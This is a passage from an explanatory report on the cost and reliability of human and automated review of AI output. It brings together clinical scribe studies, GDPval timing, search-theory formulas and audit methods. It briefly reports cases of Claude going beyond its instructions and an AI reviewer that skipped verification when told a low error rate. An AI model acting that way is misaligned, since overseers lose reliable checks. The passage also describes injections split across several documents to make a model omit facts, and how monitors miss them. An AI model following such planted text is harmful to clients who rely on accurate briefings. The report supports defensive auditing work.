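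By Anthropic's counts, adding the testers' review to the automated check would have stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the check had blocked, so the ones that got past it were also harder for people to spot.

Anthropic published these results to support a switch from human approval to the automated check. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and the announcement doesn't report how often they rejected safe commands. The planted commands weren't prompt injections, and a person could recognise each one as dangerous just by reading it. The check did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

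### What a reviewer would need to see

Permission requests and review screens usually focus on what the agent is doing. In the study by Tang and colleagues, participants saw the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and participants often didn't know whether it had checked things like hidden fees or privacy terms. The researchers recommend that confirmation requests show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious features it found.

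Even an accurate description of an action may not show where its details came from. Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents the agent has read. This keeps hostile text away from the check, but it also prevents the check from distinguishing details found in a document from details the agent made up. A person who sees only the proposed action can't distinguish them either.

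For the briefing that left out the lenders' conditions, the proposed action would be to send the client a briefing, which is exactly what the operator wanted. The table shows what a reviewer could learn about this briefing from different screens.

| What the screen shows | What the reviewer could find |
|---|---|
| The briefing alone | Nothing obviously wrong |
| The briefing and the filing | The missing conditions, but not why they are missing |
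| The briefing and the press release | A request to follow a style note, but not the note |
| The briefing and all the sources, with their origins | Both parts of the instruction, and the fact that the company supplied them |
| All of these, plus a draft written from the filing alone | The conditions that the other documents caused the model to leave out |

The last screen helps the reviewer most, because the differences between the two drafts show where to look. But it requires a second draft, and some differences will be harmless, since news articles and emails should add something to a briefing.

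No published study appears to have measured how often people using any of these screens catch an injection spread across several inputs. Li and colleagues don't describe any of their nine attacks as split this way. Tests of AI systems often don't include a human reviewer. *VPI-Bench* (2025), which tests injections in emails, messages and pop-ups, assumes that nobody is supervising the agent, though it acknowledges that a real user might see the hostile text and step in.

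The closest measurement is from *CARE*, in which clinicians with the source beside them found about half of the ordinary omissions. Reviewers may do better or worse at finding deliberate omissions.

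## What does human review cost, and when does it pay?

A reviewer who has the filing, the press release, the email and a second draft is the most likely to find the missing loan conditions, but also has the most to read. Whether that reading is worthwhile depends on how long it takes and how much harm an error would do once it reached a client.

### Reviewing a day's work

In OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had models and experienced professionals do real tasks from 44 occupations. For a set of 220 tasks, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes per task, which would cost $361 in wages. Another professional needed 109 minutes, or $86 in wages, to judge a model's attempt.

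GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times as fast as a person, in roughly 4.5 minutes. But somebody has to review every attempt, and redo the task when the attempt isn't good enough. If reviewers accept a share w of the attempts:

expected time = drafting time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task by hand

Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time. At that rate, the expected time is 4.5 minutes for drafting, 109 for review, and 0.61 × 404 for redoing failed tasks by hand. The total is 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so using it would have taken longer than doing the task by hand. If we ignore the short drafting time, a model has to succeed in at least 109/404 of its attempts, or about 27%, before trying it saves time.

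The formula assumes that a professional who rejects an attempt starts again from nothing. Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, points out in *Counting the Bandages* that some failed attempts need only a small correction. If corrections took no time, the process would be 3.56 times as fast as working by hand. Even a perfect model that produced its work instantly would make the process only about 3.7 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes.

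Both times are approximate. The professionals estimated how long their own tasks took, and the graders were comparing two or more pieces of work, not checking one before sending it to a client. The formula also treats every review as perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

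### Editing clinical notes

Reviewing a short document takes minutes. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note drafted by an AI scribe. They add that few studies measure this work.

Clinicians in Sweden spent less time editing notes in routine practice. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) report a median editing time of 93 seconds and a mean of 226 seconds for notes by 1,295 clinicians. Editing time did not fall with experience, with a median of 84.0 seconds in clinicians' first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. Some of the researchers have ties to the company that sells the scribe.

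That study measured time from a clinician's first edit to the last, which included pauses but left out any reading before the first edit. Another 138,196 notes had no recorded edits. The records don't distinguish clinicians who read one of these notes carefully and found nothing wrong from those who never read it. Other clinicians may have discarded the note or edited it in a different program.

The time saved also depends on what editing replaces. In a small orthopaedic study, *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, physicians took 55 seconds to edit an AI note and 81 seconds to write their own. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians in 14 American emergency departments typed 722 fewer characters per note when they used an AI scribe, but spent about as long editing. The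 editing measure excluded the time clinicians spent composing the first version of an ordinary note, so the scribe may still have saved time overall.

Reviewers also differ widely in how much they edit, which an average doesn't show. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that in a pilot of another scribe, one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words in a draft and another changed 69.3%.

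### Replies to patients

AI-drafted replies to patients save little time, partly because clinicians also have to read the drafts they don't use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system. Using a draft cut message turnaround time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. The researchers estimated that reading the draft as well as the patient's message took 135% longer than reading the message alone.

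Users at a Dutch hospital were more enthusiastic and started from the draft 58% of the time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that they wrote their replies faster but spent longer reading before they acted, so the total time was similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their burden.

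*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dartmouth College, used an LLM judge to compare LLM-drafted replies to patients with replies that clinicians had written. It estimated that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce it by 24%, so much of the remaining editing comes from differences between clinicians. Patient Care Online's article on the study, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), reported that drafts "could add editing work", but noted that the study's announcement gave no measurements of clinicians' time.

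The 26% measures overlap, and drafts with that much overlap could still create extra work. In the best result, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the draft contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but only 20% of the draft was usable. At those rates, a clinician who wanted a ten-sentence reply would receive about 21 sentences, keep four, delete 17 and write six. Whether that is quicker than writing all ten depends on how long it takes to read and reject the 17.

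### How long should a reviewer keep looking?

Lijo also offers a way to calculate the best review time. It comes from search theory, which US Navy analysts worked on in the 1940s. If a reviewer searches steadily, with no clue to where an error is, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With k at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten.

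Suppose that a share q of drafts contain an error. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and an error that escapes costs somebody c minutes later. The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is then

V + q × [(1 − e^(−V/k)) × R + e^(−V/k) × c]

Each extra minute of checking costs one minute. It finds an error with a probability of about q × e^(−V/k) / k, and each error found saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should therefore stop when

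q × e^(−V/k) × (c − R) / k = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = k × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = k / (c − R)

When the draft error rate q is below the break-even rate q₀, checking costs more than the errors it would prevent, so the best checking time is zero.

Suppose 5% of the service's 1,000 weekly briefings contain an error, k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an error that reaches a client takes 600 minutes of apologies, corrections and rework. The break-even error rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. The best checking time is 5 × ln(5.9), or 8.9 minutes per briefing. The table compares this time with other choices.

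| Minutes per briefing | Hours of review and repair | Flawed briefings delivered | Hours lost to those errors | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 89 | 18 | 184 | 273 |
| 8.9 | 155 | 8 | 85 | 240 |
| 20 | 342 | 1 | 9 | 351 |

At 8.9 minutes per briefing, reading takes 148 of the 155 hours. Review halves the total cost, but more review isn't always better. At half an hour per briefing, almost no errors would escape, but the total cost would be about 510 hours, slightly more than delivering everything unread. The total changes slowly near the best reading time, so an operator doesn't need an exact value of k.

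At the average wage of the reviewers in *GDPval*, about $47 an hour, those 148 hours would cost around $7,000 a week, or $7 per briefing. For comparison, the more expensive of the two omission checks that Fox and colleagues tested cost $0.45 per note.

### Better drafts save time before they reduce errors

Under these assumptions, a better model doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach clients until its drafts are good enough to send without review.

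| Flawed drafts per 1,000 | Best minutes per briefing | Reading hours per week | Flawed briefings delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.3 | 206 | 8 |
| 50 | 8.9 | 148 | 8 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 72 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The number stays at about 8 because the reviewer stops when the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to 0.85%, and they reach that point sooner with better drafts. Each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens checking by k × ln 10 minutes, or 11.5 minutes here, as long as the lower rate is still above break-even.

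When errors are easier to find, fewer escape and the total loss falls. Suppose that showing the source cell beside each figure cut k from 5 minutes to 2. The break-even rate would fall to 0.34% and the best checking time to 5.4 minutes. About 3 flawed briefings would reach clients instead of 8, and the total loss would fall from 240 hours to 131. An operator choosing between a slightly more accurate model and a better review screen should consider the screen first.

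Lijo tested how far these results depend on the assumptions. When the chance of finding an error followed other curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm, and the share of outputs delivered with an error changed with the quality of the drafts. The result also changed slightly when the reviewer stopped at the first error, with 0.84% of outputs still containing an error when 2% of drafts were flawed and 0.60% when 30% were. The exact figure of 8 therefore depends on the assumptions, but there's still good reason to expect reviewers to spend less time on better drafts.

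### Errors that take too long to find

A reviewer can compare a figure with the filing in a minute. Finding a missing lawsuit may mean reading the whole filing, so k could be an hour. With 5% of drafts flawed and the other values unchanged, checking is worthwhile only if k is below 0.05 × 590, or 29.5 minutes, so by this formula an hour-long search is not worth doing.

The omission is still harmful because the 50 flawed briefings would take up 500 hours, so the operator has a reason to find a faster way to search for it. A list of important facts from the filing, like the one Fox and colleagues used for medical notes, would let the reviewer look for the lawsuit by name.

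More time may also fail to help. The formula assumes that a reviewer who keeps searching will eventually find every error, but a reviewer without the filing could reread the briefing all day and never learn of the lawsuit. Even with the source open, the clinicians in *CARE* found only about half of the omissions. If a is the largest share of errors that a reviewer can ever find, the catch rate becomes

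a × (1 − e^(−V/k))

and the break-even rate rises to k / (a × (c − R)). With a at 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the best checking time falls from 8.9 minutes to 5.4. About 33 of the 50 flawed briefings still reach clients, and review reduces the total cost only from 500 hours to 428.

The formula works poorly for errors of tone. One briefing that calls a steady result "strong" may do so little damage that c is smaller than R, so correcting it isn't worthwhile. The harm comes from hundreds of such briefings, and reviewers can't find that pattern by spending longer on one. Comparing a sample of briefings with a fixed reference set is a better use of the same hours.

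Lijo's calculation also doesn't account for drafts with several errors, or for reviewers who raise false alarms or introduce errors of their own.

### Who pays for an escaped error?

The 600 minutes matter as much as any other figure in the example, and Lijo doesn't measure what escaped errors cost. An operator can instead calculate how expensive an error would have to be to change the decision:

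break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

If using AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when each extra error loses less than 600 minutes on average (18/0.03).

Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% answered correctly. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% answered correctly. Using GPT-4 saved an average of 6.8 minutes per consultant but added 13.9 wrong answers per hundred, so it was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes.

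The person who saves time by skipping review is often not the one harmed by the resulting errors. In the briefing service, review and repair take 155 hours of the operator's time, while clients may bear much of the harm from errors that reach them. A manager who counts only the department's own hours will conclude that skipping review saves nearly four full-time jobs.

### What over-trust costs

The best checking time depends on how many drafts the reviewer believes are flawed. If 5% of the briefings are flawed but the reviewer believes only 0.5% are, checking doesn't seem worthwhile, because 0.5% is below the break-even rate. The reviewer skips it, and the total time lost rises from 240 hours to 500. A reviewer who instead believes that 50% are flawed will spend 20.4 minutes on each briefing, for a total of about 357 hours. Overestimating the rate tenfold therefore adds about 117 hours,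 less than half the 260 added by underestimating it tenfold.

Lijo proves a more general version of this that doesn't depend on the exponential curve. If reviewers choose the best checking time for the error rate they expect, trusting the drafts more never leads them to check for longer. Too much trust can therefore make the work faster and worse, but it can't improve both speed and quality.

An experiment on AI reviewers supports this. Each draft gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and at most one of the nine figures was wrong. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the figures in the companies' filings one line at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each undetected error as ten hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

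In the main test, 12 of 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate of 30%, it corrected all 12. When told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the 40 drafts, and 9 of the finished briefs (22.5%) still had a wrong figure. By the time values in the prompt, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors.

The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, and all the errors that escaped were in figures it hadn't checked. Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

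The formula predicts that checking should increase gradually with the error rate, but in 96% of the reviews where the reviewer knew the true rate, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in about three in four reviews, and at 10% or more, it checked everything in every review. A full check caught every error, so the experiment couldn't test the prediction that as drafts improve, the share of flawed finished briefs stays the same until the reviewer stops checking.

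Review can also waste time and money. In another test, the reviewer received 20 unaltered drafts from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and no information about that model's record. The reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing, because the drafts had no errors. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

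These results come from one AI reviewer with the costs written into its prompt, so they are not direct evidence about people. The consultants with GPT-4 were also faster and more often wrong, as we would expect if they trusted it too much. But Lijo notes that they may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had few consequences. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that varied the stakes or told participants how often the AI was wrong.

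### Spending limited review time

So far, the reviewer has spent the same time on every briefing, but an automated check can help the operator divide that time better. Suppose the service's LLM judge flags 67% of flawed outputs and 7% of sound ones, the rates Sinha measured on HaluEval. If 50 of 1,000 briefings are flawed, the judge flags 100 briefings. About a third of those contain an error, compared with 1.8% of the other 900.

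The next table compares four ways of using the reviewers, with the same values of k, R and c as before. The total includes repairs and ten hours for each flawed briefing that reaches a client.

| What reviewers read | Reading hours | Flawed briefings delivered | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, for 8.9 minutes each | 148 | 8 | 240 |
| The 100 flagged, for 18.4 minutes each | 31 | 17 | 210 |
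| The 100 flagged, for 18.4 minutes each, and 100 others at random, for 8.9 minutes each | 45 | 16 | 209 |
| The 100 flagged, for 18.4 minutes each, and the other 900, for 3.9 minutes each | 89 | 8 | 180 |

Reading only the flagged briefings costs less in total than reading every briefing for the same length of time, but twice as many errors reach clients. The cheapest choice is to read every briefing and spend more time on each flagged one. If reviewers don't have the 89 hours this takes, reading a random sample of the unflagged briefings adds almost nothing to the total cost, because catching errors saves about as much as the reading costs. The operator also learns from the sample what kinds of error the judge misses.

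These figures probably overstate the value of reading unflagged briefings, because the errors that a check misses may also be harder for people to catch, as they were in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands. If k for the remaining errors is above 10.8 minutes, reading the unflagged briefings costs more than the errors it would prevent, and the only reason to sample them is to learn which errors remain.

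*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines a similar choice by using data from real cases to simulate reviews for SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states where wrong payments make up 6% or more of benefits will have to pay for part of the benefits themselves. For some states, that could cost more than a billion dollars a year.

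The simulation used government audits of past payments and compared three strategies. In one, a statistical model ranked cases by their risk of error, and staff searched the riskiest first. In another, an AI system flagged specific discrepancies, and staff checked only those. In the combined strategy, staff checked all the flags, then searched the unflagged cases in order of risk.

Chohlas-Wood did not use an AI system, but assumed that one would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags would be real errors. Checking a flag would take 5 minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, would take 10 minutes and succeed half the time.

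Under those assumptions, staff would correct errors much faster by checking flags than by ordinary searching. Each correction from a flag would take 5/(0.8 × 0.8), or 7.8 minutes, of staff time. Most parts they search contain no error, but even if every part did, an ordinary search would take 20 minutes per correction.

In the audits, 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) were at or above the 6% limit. The combined strategy brought 26 of them below the limit, risk ranking brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both risk ranking and the combined strategy succeeded, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much.

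AI flags alone failed in some places because the system can't flag what the file doesn't contain. If an applicant never mentioned a second job, the documents may still agree with one another. In Massachusetts, staff checked every flag and the error rate was still above the limit. In California, flags alone were enough, and risk ranking took about ten times as much staff time.

The sevenfold difference in cost fell to 2.5-fold when the simulation assumed that ordinary searches succeed 90% of the time, and rose to 14-fold when it assumed that they take 20 minutes. The combined strategy remained cheaper in most of the jurisdictions under every set of assumptions that Chohlas-Wood tried. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the systems, and nobody has yet shown that an AI can find these errors as reliably as the simulation assumes.

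Under the combined strategy, staff check the flags in a case but don't search the rest of it, so any error the AI missed stays there. An operator could easily copy this weakness. When Chohlas-Wood let staff also search the unflagged parts of those cases, working in order of risk throughout, all 27 jurisdictions got below the limit, but usually at a higher cost.

Reviewing the unflagged cases in order of risk should find more errors per hour than reviewing them at random. However, the riskiest cases aren't typical of the rest, so an operator can't use their error rate to estimate how many errors remain in the unreviewed cases. To estimate that, the operator has to review some cases chosen at random, even though many of them will be correct.

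## How can an operator estimate the errors that nobody caught?

The briefing service's logs show how many drafts the LLM judge flagged and what the reviewers changed. If they list 60 corrected errors for one week, the drafts may have contained 65 errors, of which 5 reached clients, or 600, of which 540 did. The logs would look the same in both cases, because

errors found = errors present × catch rate

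and the logs supply only the number on the left. A fall from 60 to 40 could mean that the drafts had improved or that the reviewers had become less careful.

To estimate how many errors nobody caught, the operator needs information from outside the logs. They can audit a random sample of delivered briefings, plant errors and measure how many are caught, or compare what two reviewers find. They can also check the same briefings with a different method to see how much the estimate depends on the method used.

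### Auditing delivered briefings

In a blind audit, someone picks delivered briefings at random and checks each one against its sources, without knowing whether the judge flagged it or who approved it. The sample has to include briefings that reviewers corrected, since a correction can introduce an error.

A clean audit doesn't prove that no errors remain. If a share p of delivered briefings contain an error, the chance that n random briefings are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

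(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean audits, the error rate is therefore below about 3%. Lijo uses this rule to work out when an operator can safely stop checking drafts. The break-even error rate in the example was 0.85%, and showing that drafts fall below it takes 352 audits without an error. Showing the same for the escape rate takes 352 clean audits of delivered briefings, even if the service delivers ten times as many.

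Even a good service can easily fail this test. If its true escape rate is 0.2%, the chance that all 352 briefings are error-free is only 49%. An operator who decides in advance to allow one error needs about 560 audits.

The formula also assumes that the auditor finds every error. If the auditor finds only a share a of them, n audits that turn up no errors show that the error rate is below about 3/(a × n). The clinicians in *CARE* had the source open and found about half of the omissions. If an auditor with the same detection rate found no omissions in 352 briefings, the operator could conclude only that fewer than about 1.7% lacked an important fact.

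Comparing two systems also takes large samples. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted errors in 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes. In a subsample of 115 notes, 27.8% had an error, with a 95% range of 20.5% to 36.6%. They warn that a sample of this size won't distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

An audit is weaker when the people who used the drafts also judge them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. That is about as many as Lijo's 352, but the physicians were assessing notes of their own consultations. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the notes, which the study describes as a likely undercount, according to Fox and colleagues.

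### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Seeded errors supply the catch rate that the logs lack. The operator plants errors in some drafts, sends them through the usual checks and review, and removes any that survive before delivery. If the process catches a share s of the seeds and finds f real errors, then

errors present ≈ f / s

errors missed ≈ f × (1 − s) / s

With 60 real errors found and 40 of 50 seeds caught, the estimate is 75 errors present and 15 missed.

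*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker, built on GPT-5, that flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes in each of 2,500 published AI papers. The researchers confirmed 83.2% of a sample of 316 flags, so about 3.9 of the 4.66 were probably real. The checker also caught 60% of 90 mistakes they had planted in five of their own papers. Dividing 3.9 by 0.6 gives about 6.5 mistakes per paper, of which the checker missed about 2.6.

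Bianchi and colleagues don't make this calculation and say only that their count is probably too low. With 90 planted mistakes, the true catch rate could be from 50% to 70%, which would put the total between 5.6 and 7.8. This range holds only if the planted mistakes were as hard to find as the real ones.

### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

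The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the final 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Pooling the findings of the general-purpose models raised the total to 91, and adding the commercial tools raised it to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

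Pooling also creates more to read. The eleven systems that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong, so the test gives catch rates but no false-alarm rates. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the AI judge that matched them to comments, so small differences between systems mean little.

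### How unrealistic seeds mislead

How many planted errors reviewers catch depends on how obvious the errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. A subtle numerical error changed the second decimal of a figure in the abstract, a clear one might swap two digits, and a blatant one could make percentages add up to more than 100. Almost all of the twelve AI reviewers caught more errors as severity rose. The three strongest caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

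They also gave the reviewers copies of the papers without the planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on these copies were clearly false. This is a share of flags, not papers, so it doesn't show how often a sound paper would get a false alarm.

An operator who plants only obvious errors will underestimate how many real ones reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors but only 50% of the errors that models actually make, and they find 45 real errors. Dividing 45 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 50 real errors, 5 of them missed, but there are actually 90, with 45 missed.

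Estimating each type of error separately helps, because a high catch rate on easy types can otherwise hide a low one on hard types. Litvak suggests weighting the errors found in real papers by type, so that if a system catches only 10% of one type, each error of that type it finds counts as ten. But if it catches none of the seeded errors of some type, it will probably find no real ones either. The estimate is then 0/0, which is consistent with any number of missed errors. This was the case for the seven omissions.

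A planted error can also turn out not to be an error. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes a test that used planted diagnoses, each a possible diagnosis that the patient's record supposedly didn't support. A clinician judged only 14 of 24 to be genuine errors. A reviewer who caught those 14 and ignored the other ten would have appeared to miss 42% of the errors.

Omissions are particularly hard to plant realistically, because documents repeat important facts. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used to test LLM judges, more than half of the critical details they graded appeared more than once. A test made only of complete omissions would therefore leave out partial omissions, which are common and which their detectors almost never caught.

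Planting too many errors may also make reviewers more watchful than usual. Planting ten errors a week among 1,000 briefings would avoid most of this problem, but the operator would then need ten weeks to collect 100 results.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who review the same briefings separately can compare the errors they found to estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of a fish population. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

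If one reviewer finds 30 errors, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the second reviewer has found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%. If the second reviewer also catches 60% of all errors, then 24 is 60% of the total:

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors that each reviewer found, and m is the number that both found. The two lists contain 36 different errors, so about 4 remain uncaught. This method uses real errors, so nobody has to invent realistic errors to plant.

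This method works only if the errors that one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to catch. Suppose there are 50 easy errors, each of which either reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 50 hard ones with a 10% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 45 errors, and 32.5 of these are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 62, which suggests that about 5 errors remain after both reviews, but more than 42 actually do.

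Anthropic's test of dangerous commands shows the same bias with real data. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, people rejected 143, and 137 were caught by both. The formula gives 937 × 143 / 137, or 978 commands in total, which would mean that 35 got past both. The true number was 110. The estimate was too low because people and the automated check tended to miss the same commands.

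Two LLM judges with similar training are a worse pair for this estimate. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, and the repeat runs found no new errors. If two runs of GPT-5.5 both find the same 71 errors, the formula gives a total of 71 × 71 / 71 = 71, which implies that none remain, although 29 do.

Using models from different companies helps, as the rise from 71 to 91 shows, but the models still miss some of the same errors. If Litvak's eleven systems had missed errors independently, and every error had been equally hard to find, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Together they would almost certainly have found all 100 errors, but they found only 93.

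An operator should therefore usually treat the two-reviewer estimate as a minimum. But the estimate can be too high if the reviewers look for different things. If one checks figures and the other looks for missing facts, they will find few of the same errors, and dividing by that small overlap inflates the estimate.

### Why two instruments give different error rates

In a five-country study, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. According to Fox and colleagues, the study is a preprint that Bergman and colleagues posted in August 2026. It compared AI notes with clinician-written ones for 385 consultations. The researchers deliberately used two reviewers of different sensitivity and presented the results as a range. They all have ties to the company whose scribe they tested.

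The true rate doesn't have to lie within that range. If a reviewer flags a share c of flawed notes and a share a of sound ones, and the true share of flawed notes is p, then

share flagged = c × p + a × (1 − p)

p = (share flagged − a) / (c − a)

If an automated reviewer catches 60% of flawed notes and flags 24.4% of all notes, the true share of notes with flaws would be 35% if it wrongly flagged 5% of sound notes, but 11% if it wrongly flagged 20%.

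The clinicians' 6.2% is probably too low. Physicians in Biro's experiment caught 25% to 35% of the planted errors. If clinicians with that catch rate and no false alarms reported errors in 6.2% of notes, the true rate would be between 18% and 25%. The program's 24.4% falls within that range, but the catch rate comes from a different task. The accuracy of the 24.4% depends on how many of the program's extra flags were real errors, and clinicians often disagree about such flags. Until someone settles how many were real, an operator deciding how much review to fund would be safer planning for 24.4%.

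An error estimate can depend even more on how errors are defined than on who counts them. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge 1,295 possible errors in the 115 notes twice, changing only the instruction. The model upheld 9.3% of them under a strict instruction to reject any it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

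*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) reports a similar effect for invented claims. The average rate was 35.2% when the judge required literal support in the transcript and 9.1% when it allowed reasonable medical inferences. Human annotators' average was 10.4%. The second judge came closer to that average, but it may have flagged different claims.

| What changed | What the rate counts | Lower rate | Higher rate |
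|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians or an automated reviewer (Bergman) | Notes with an error | 6.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.5, both strict (Fox) | Notes with an error | 27.8% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, strict or lenient (Fox) | Notes with an error | 27.8% | 96.5% |
| Inferences allowed or not (*Beyond Literal Summarization*) | Invented claims | 9.1% | 35.2% |

Human reviewers didn't clearly support the strict standard. Two clinicians separately judged 46 possible errors, 13 of which the strict review had rejected and the rest of which it had upheld. They considered all 13 genuine, but they rejected only one of the 46, so they may have tended to agree that a suggested error was real. Fox and colleagues don't treat either standard as correct.

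How strictly reviewers judge claims also changes which errors appear common. Strict reviewers upheld 32.2% of claims about a wrong dose or measured value, but only 6.1% of claims about an omission. A reviewer can settle a claim about a dose by reading the transcript, but has to use judgment to decide whether a missing fact belonged in the note. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* shows why that can be difficult. An audit of 50 LLM drafts found six omissions, but when six physicians wrote notes by hand for the same cases, 58% of those notes left out the same item.

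The operator of the briefing service should write down what counts as an error before the audit and use the same rules each time. A new auditor, like a new judge model, should first rescore some old briefings. Otherwise, a fall in the error rate may only mean that the new auditor is more lenient.

### Which methods suit which errors

| Error | Blind audit | Seeded errors | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
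| Wrong figures | Works | Works if the seeds resemble real slips | Gives a minimum |
| Omissions | Works if the auditor starts from the source | Works for the kinds of facts removed | Usually far too low |
| Tone shifts | Works for batches, not single briefings | Works if the operator alters a whole batch | Unreliable |
| Spread injections | Doesn't work | Works for the attack designs tested | Doesn't work |

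Figures are the easiest to audit because the filing usually gives a definite answer. Seeded errors should copy mistakes that models make, such as taking last year's figure or reading a figure stated in thousands as single dollars. Random changes to digits would mostly test for an error that the larger models seldom make.

To find omissions, the auditor should list the important facts in the filing before reading the briefing. For a few companies, the auditor should also search court records and news independently, in case the program never collected the relevant filing. The operator can test whether anyone would notice a missing filing by removing one from a test bundle.

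For tone, the operator needs to count shifts across many briefings. The operator can make a test batch slightly warmer, for example by changing "steady" to "solid", and see whether the monitor or an editor detects it. Using two reviewers helps little because they may disagree about which sentences are too warm. Their lists will then overlap little, and the formula will give a high estimate of missed errors because of differences of opinion.

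Random audits can't put a useful upper limit on the risk from injections spread across documents, because attackers choose when to attack and which companies to target. A month of clean briefings may only mean that nobody attacked. Instead, the operator can split a harmless instruction between a press release and an email in a test bundle, then record whether the filters, the judge and the reviewers catch it. Repeated tests give a catch rate for that design, but an attacker who learns which designs the service tests can use another.
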